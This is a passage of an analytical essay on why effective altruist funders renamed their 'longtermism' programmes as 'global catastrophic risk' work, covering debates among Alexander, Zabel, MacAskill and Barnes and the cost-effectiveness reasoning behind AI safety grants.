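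The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion that April in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"* (2022). He thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons rarely disagreed in practice. He was reacting to how prominent longtermism had become in the movement's branding. The FTX Future Fund had just launched, and William MacAskill was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, his case for longtermism. Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Alexander put this in deliberately inflammatory terms: if you are under about 50, AI might kill you and everyone you know. He thought the two groups might disagree about adding 0.01% a year to economic growth, a gain that compounds over centuries, but he seldom saw longtermists work on such things.

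To support this, Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. He thought $30 million spent on preventing an apocalypse could probably reduce the risk by much more than that. His break-even figure is equivalent to a reduction of about 0.003 percentage points per $1 billion. At roughly that rate, AI safety spending does as much good as malaria nets for someone who counts only present lives. So his claim that the philosophy makes little practical difference depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk.

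Claire Zabel had more influence over grants than either of them because she led Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-growth team. She wrote a memo for a July 2022 retreat and published it in June 2023 as her own view, not the funder's. She and many of her colleagues had come to AI through effective altruism and then longtermism, but she doubted that anyone who first learned of the danger in 2022 would recruit others that way. She thought they would be more likely to say that a few reckless people might get you and your family killed. She listed several changes since the early 2010s, including Covid and better arguments from more credible people, but by 2023 she thought progress in AI mattered most. She also acknowledged that she knew of relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk who had come in through existential risk alone, which was evidence against her proposal.

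In the comments on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, MacAskill told Alexander that he was happy to promote both ideas and see which caught on, but preferred longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. He worried about teaching people a means without the goal. Campaigners in the 1970s had taught environmentalists to oppose nuclear power, and many still did after it had become one of the best clean sources of energy. Recruits who knew only that AI might kill them could make similar mistakes. They might overlook the danger that people would control AI successfully and use it to lock in bad values, move on to something else if AI progress slowed, or decide that aligned AI could do so much for them personally that the world should build it faster.

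When extended to future generations, Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence gives some support to the last of these warnings. Under this model, people who care only about their own life expectancy should usually launch much sooner than people who care only about humanity's survival. Both groups would fund alignment research but vote differently on a long pause.

### The new names

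The table lists the main changes. Its last column distinguishes appeals to moral robustness, meaning that the work looks good under many moral views, from changes in wording.

| Date | Change | Main reason given | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | Open Philanthropy's "Longtermism" portfolio became "Global Catastrophic Risks", and "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" became "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" | The dangers could threaten many people soon | Moral robustness, with some change in recruitment |
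| By November 2023 | Giving What We Can's cause area "creating a better future" became "reducing global catastrophic risks" | Donors can support the same work for different reasons | Moral robustness |
| November 2023 | The Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund | Longview took full charge of the fund | Wording only |
| October 2025 | Open Philanthropy's "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" became "Navigating Transformative AI" | Some people thought the funder opposed AI | Mostly wording, with a slightly wider scope |
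| From November 2025 | Coefficient Giving listed a "Global Catastrophic Risk" worldview where Karnofsky had written of a long-termist one | None for the name | Wording, alongside a firmer refusal to compare worldviews |

None of these changes made the estimates behind the grants more robust. In 2016, before the new names, Karnofsky already preferred work that would be useful however AI developed, and this was a reason for training people from then on.

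Open Philanthropy's stated criterion for grants changed the most. In 2021, Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that staff tended to judge longtermist grants by how much they raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future. By April 2024, the criterion was how much a grant "reduces the chance of a catastrophic event that endangers billions of people", according to *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*.

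Taken literally, the two tests can favour different grants. Suppose one grant cuts the chance of a pandemic that kills 3 billion people by one in 1,000, and another cuts the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. The first is ten times as good by the new test and would be expected to save more people alive today (3 million against 800,000). The second is probably better by the old test, if the survivors of the pandemic would recover. Refuges from which a few people could rebuild civilisation do well by the old test but badly by the new one, because they don't make the catastrophe less likely.

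There is little sign that staff applied the new test so literally. They described it as "something like" how they evaluated grants, just as Karnofsky had described the old one. Much of the surrounding text also stayed the same apart from the team's name, including a warning that some key premises wouldn't become clear for decades. Keeping that warning would be odd if the portfolio now addressed only dangers expected within a few years.

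Recruitment changed somewhat. In March 2022 Zabel's team wanted to find more people suited to "longtermist priority projects". Under its new name, the team wanted more people "who aim to prevent catastrophic events", with a special focus on AI and biosecurity, though Open Philanthropy still spoke of protecting the future of human civilisation. In 2023 the team expected to spend proportionally more on recruiting for particular causes and less on effective altruism. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy still listed the team's fellowships for university organisers and its funding for translations about effective altruism. When the funder became Coefficient Giving, it split the programme between two funds but kept the same people doing the same work. The funder doesn't seem to have published figures on whether the new language brought in different recruits.

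Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, gave the clearest argument from moral robustness. It wanted a category that donors with different values could support, whether they hoped to protect future generations or people alive today. The category could still include projects that make sense only to a longtermist. Under its new title, Giving What We Can's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* still made the longtermist case, appealing to "the entire trajectory of humanity" and to our children's children.

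The Longtermism Fund is the best example of a name change without a change in grantmaking. Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can started it in August 2022 for donors who wanted to support longtermist work (*Announcing the Longtermism Fund*). Townsend (2023) wrote in *Evaluation report* that the fund's transfer to Longview and its new name did "not represent a material change" to its grantmaking. Townsend disclosed a conflict of interest, since his employer, Giving What We Can, had helped create the fund, but he had also seen some of the private reasoning behind the grants.

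The fund's later grants are easy to justify without appealing to the far future. Longview's 2024 report on the fund lists about $1.3 million in new grants, of which $733,000 went to six European organisations working on the EU's AI Act. The rest went to placing technical experts in government, policy advice in Britain, nuclear deterrence and talks between American and Chinese experts. But the fund had always favoured projects that ordinary donors could understand, so it might well have made the same grants under its old name. The fund's description changed later than its name. In late 2024 Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* still described the fund's purpose as safeguarding the long-term future, and by early 2026 Giving What We Can had replaced this with "global security risks from emerging technologies". Longview is closing the fund this year, after more than $3.5 million in grants,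 and explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that running a public fund takes time away from advising major donors.

The AI programme's new name dropped the language of risk. Open Philanthropy said in its *AI Program Update* (2025) that some people had mistaken it for an opponent of technology, and that it wanted room to fund work on the benefits of AI, such as faster science. It said it was not leaving any area of grantmaking and would evaluate grants as before, with the vast majority still aimed at preventing catastrophe. It also noted that work on the benefits could be described as reducing the risk that humanity misses the best outcomes. That description sounds closer to Bostrom's idea of existential risk than to concerns about pandemics or war, so the slightly wider scope may give the far future more influence.

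### Four worldviews without an exchange rate

After changing its name on 18 November 2025, Coefficient Giving published *Worldview Diversification*, a new account of how it divides its money. It names four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and one that includes animals. The Global Catastrophic Risk worldview focuses on "low-probability but high-impact events" that could do extraordinary harm or permanently curtail humanity's potential. The last part is almost word for word Bostrom's definition of existential risk, so the new category keeps the long-term view. "Low-probability" fits AI poorly, given the median estimate of 25% at the February 2026 summit.

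The reasoning changed more than the label. In 2016 Karnofsky had relied heavily on diminishing returns, which can't justify funding malaria nets when a rival cause is worth a trillion times as much. Coefficient Giving now relies mostly on the idea that some moral views can't be compared on a common scale. It generally divides money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one, and it accepts that this doesn't maximise good by any single standard. A worldview therefore doesn't get more money just because its stakes are astronomical. Karnofsky did something close to this in practice in 2018, when he declined to use a single metric, but it is now the main argument. The funder calls this argument controversial and says it might choose differently if one worldview came to look overwhelmingly better.

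Dividing a budget among worldviews is different from choosing grants that are justified under all of them. A funder can buy malaria nets on the basis of one worldview and fund AI research on the basis of another, even if neither grant is justified under both.

A formal robustness method would set out in advance how well a grant must do across several moral views or forecasts. For example, a funder might require every grant to do at least half as much good per dollar as the best alternative under each view it takes seriously. GiveWell's cheapest programme saves a life for $3,500, so AI safety would have to save present lives for $7,000 or less each. If $1 billion cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, AI safety passes at $1,250 per life, but if the cut is only 0.001 points, it fails at $12,500. The result would therefore depend on a highly uncertain estimate of how much the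 spending reduces risk.

None of the funders discussed here appears to have adopted such a method. Coefficient Giving says it has no "precise formula" for balancing worldviews. In 2023 Longview ranked its options informally, without a fixed measure of benefit or a minimum standard for grants. Townsend came to think this might be sensible for a funder that made so few grants. The Long-Term Future Fund did score its grants, but consistent scores can all rest on the same mistaken assumption. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Clatterbuck (2024) presented Rethink Priorities' model for comparing causes. Anyone can use the model in a web browser, but no major funder is known to set its budget with it.

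### Was it public relations?

Tom Barnes of Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, guessed in November 2023 that concern about public relations explained almost all of the change. In *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), he accepted that the new language would probably bring in more money and people, but objected that it hid real differences. Preventing extinction might take humanity from none of its potential to 1% of it, while making the future go very well might take it from 1% to 100%, a gain 99 times as large. People who have heard only about catastrophes have no reason to look for the second kind of work.

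Barnes also argued that if reducing catastrophic risk helps people alive today less per dollar than other causes do, its supporters still need longtermism to justify it and should say so. If it helps them more, he couldn't see why effective altruists would keep giving to global health. He thought it somewhat deceptive to persuade people with one reason while acting on another. He also found it disorienting that the movement had promoted longtermism so loudly in 2022 and then dropped the word with hardly any explanation.

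Some participants in the discussion rejected the idea that everyone in the field was secretly a longtermist. One, who worked on technical AI safety without being a longtermist, expected more such colleagues and thought the new language described a broader coalition that already existed. Zabel replied that public relations wasn't her main reason for the change and pointed to her draft from the summer of 2022. Her preference for "catastrophic risk" had since grown stronger as forecasts put advanced AI sooner, because many people doing outreach wanted to talk about AI and were using longtermism out of habit.

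Townsend, replying for Giving What We Can in Barnes's thread, defended its decision and denied that it was about public relations. He is a fairly credible witness because he personally found longtermism very compelling and was disappointed to see the movement turn away from it.

The most useful answer to Barnes's dilemma came from someone at the Effective Institutions Project, which advises donors. The project's rough estimates suggested that preventing catastrophes was hard to beat even over ten years, if a donor accepted very uncertain figures, though it hadn't compared this work with animal welfare. On this view, global health looks best mainly to people who want strong evidence that each donation will do some good. A donor can therefore choose bed nets over AI safety because they require stronger evidence, whatever they think about future people. David Moss's reading of his survey data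 suggests the same.

Another participant thought the earlier rhetoric had been worse. The criticism is that it is misleading to warn people that AI might kill them if you seriously care only about disasters that leave almost nobody alive. That would apply to a longtermist who was indifferent to a pandemic that killed 90% of humanity, but not to Nanda, who said that preventing the collapse of civilisation seemed a worthy goal for his life.

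Barnes was probably right that the change hid differences in priorities, though public relations probably explained less of it than he claimed. His objection about honesty also applies to outreach that played down existential risk. In 2023 a working group on the movement's outreach, which included Zabel and MacAskill, answered an anonymous survey. Six of the eight respondents agreed that much outreach for effective altruism was understating the movement's concern with existential risk in a problematic way. A student who joined a general group about doing good, then found that its leaders mostly wanted to talk about AI, would have been less misled by the label "catastrophic risk".

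### FTX, the press or progress in AI?

Nanda, Alexander and Zabel all made their arguments before FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the idea didn't come from the scandal. Most organisations adopted the new names afterwards, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, so the dates alone can't show which event influenced them more.

Funders kept the term "effective altruism" even though the press had linked Bankman-Fried to it as well as to longtermism, which suggests that reputation wasn't their only reason for abandoning "longtermism". The working group, which Alexander Berger had convened partly because of FTX, was united against giving up "effective altruism". Its members rated the damage to the movement's reputation at 4.5 on average, on a scale where 5 was moderate and 10 catastrophic. They were still worried enough that seven of the eight wanted to avoid large media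 campaigns for effective altruism.

Hostile coverage of longtermism itself may have played a smaller part in the name changes than people assume. MacAskill reported in 2022 that most early coverage of his book was positive and that critics mainly attacked billionaires and utilitarianism, though he was promoting the book and may have been optimistic. He also cited tests in which "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better with the public than "existential risk". Rethink Priorities' *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, in which catastrophic risk did clearly better than longtermism, was published in November 2024, about a year after most of the new names were adopted. In the Barnes discussion, someone familiar with Rethink Priorities' research said that nobody had directly tested which language worked better for outreach. Organisations that changed their names for publicity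 were therefore relying partly on guesswork.

Progress in AI explains Zabel's change of emphasis well, but it doesn't explain why funds for pandemics and nuclear weapons also changed their names, since neither danger had grown in the same way. The desire for a broader coalition explains those changes better. Most plausibly, faster progress in AI made the shorter argument convincing, and FTX made organisations more willing to act on it. The AI programme's later name is easier to explain, because the funder said it wanted to correct a misconception about itself.

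### Did the change go too far?

The argument resumed in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas. It also decided not to fund research on digital minds, a possible new area that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Good Ventures said that its withdrawals didn't reflect the value of the work. In the forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures*, Dustin Moskovitz said he was concerned about reputation, because work on digital minds encouraged people to think that AI safety was about machines waking up, as in the *Terminator* films, when conscious AI was only one of many possible routes to disaster.

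Critics thought this confused the movement's image with its purpose. One argued that people who plan to control artificial minds ought to find out whether those minds matter morally. Another objection was that Jaan Tallinn and other donors had come to the field through its stranger ideas, so dropping those ideas could lose it money as well as talent. Moskovitz seemed surprised by this suggestion and asked for more detail. By October 2025, Good Ventures had changed its position and was open to funding research on digital minds.

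Good Ventures' withdrawals are the clearest case of a funder dropping causes during these years. But the dropped causes included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and Good Ventures kept a large AI programme. That pattern fits a general dislike of unusual causes better than a loss of faith in arguments about the far future.

More recently, some researchers have tried to bring back what Barnes feared the movement would lose. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues for improving the futures in which humanity survives, and the leaders at the February 2026 summit wanted somewhat more work on this. Both groups are asking which AI problems to work on, and the answer still depends partly on the number of future people. Neither group proposes a return to the old fundraising language.

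### A danger within a few years

The case for AI safety funding depends less on the premise of a vast future than it did in 2022, because more people expect the danger soon. By September 2026 Coefficient Giving was justifying its increased AI spending partly by pointing to experts who thought transformative AI might be only a few years away. Even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next three years would be alarming without considering the far future. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.2% chance of dying from other causes in that time, so AI would be about five times as dangerous to them as everything else combined.

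The danger doesn't have to be that close for the shorter argument to work. The Cotra forecast that Alexander used gave an even chance of transformative AI by 2052, when someone who is 25 now would be about 51. As Nanda recognized in 2022, the argument depends more on a substantial chance of disaster than on a particular date.

Good news about AI risk would weaken the case based on people alive today more than the longtermist case. If several years pass without a disaster and forecasters come to think the danger is far off or small, people who joined to protect themselves and their families will have less reason to stay, while those who joined for the sake of future generations will still have one as long as their work can reduce the remaining risk. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill gave this as a reason to keep talking about longtermism. Seeing who stayed would also show, better than any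 survey so far, how many people in AI safety had been motivated by concern for the far future.
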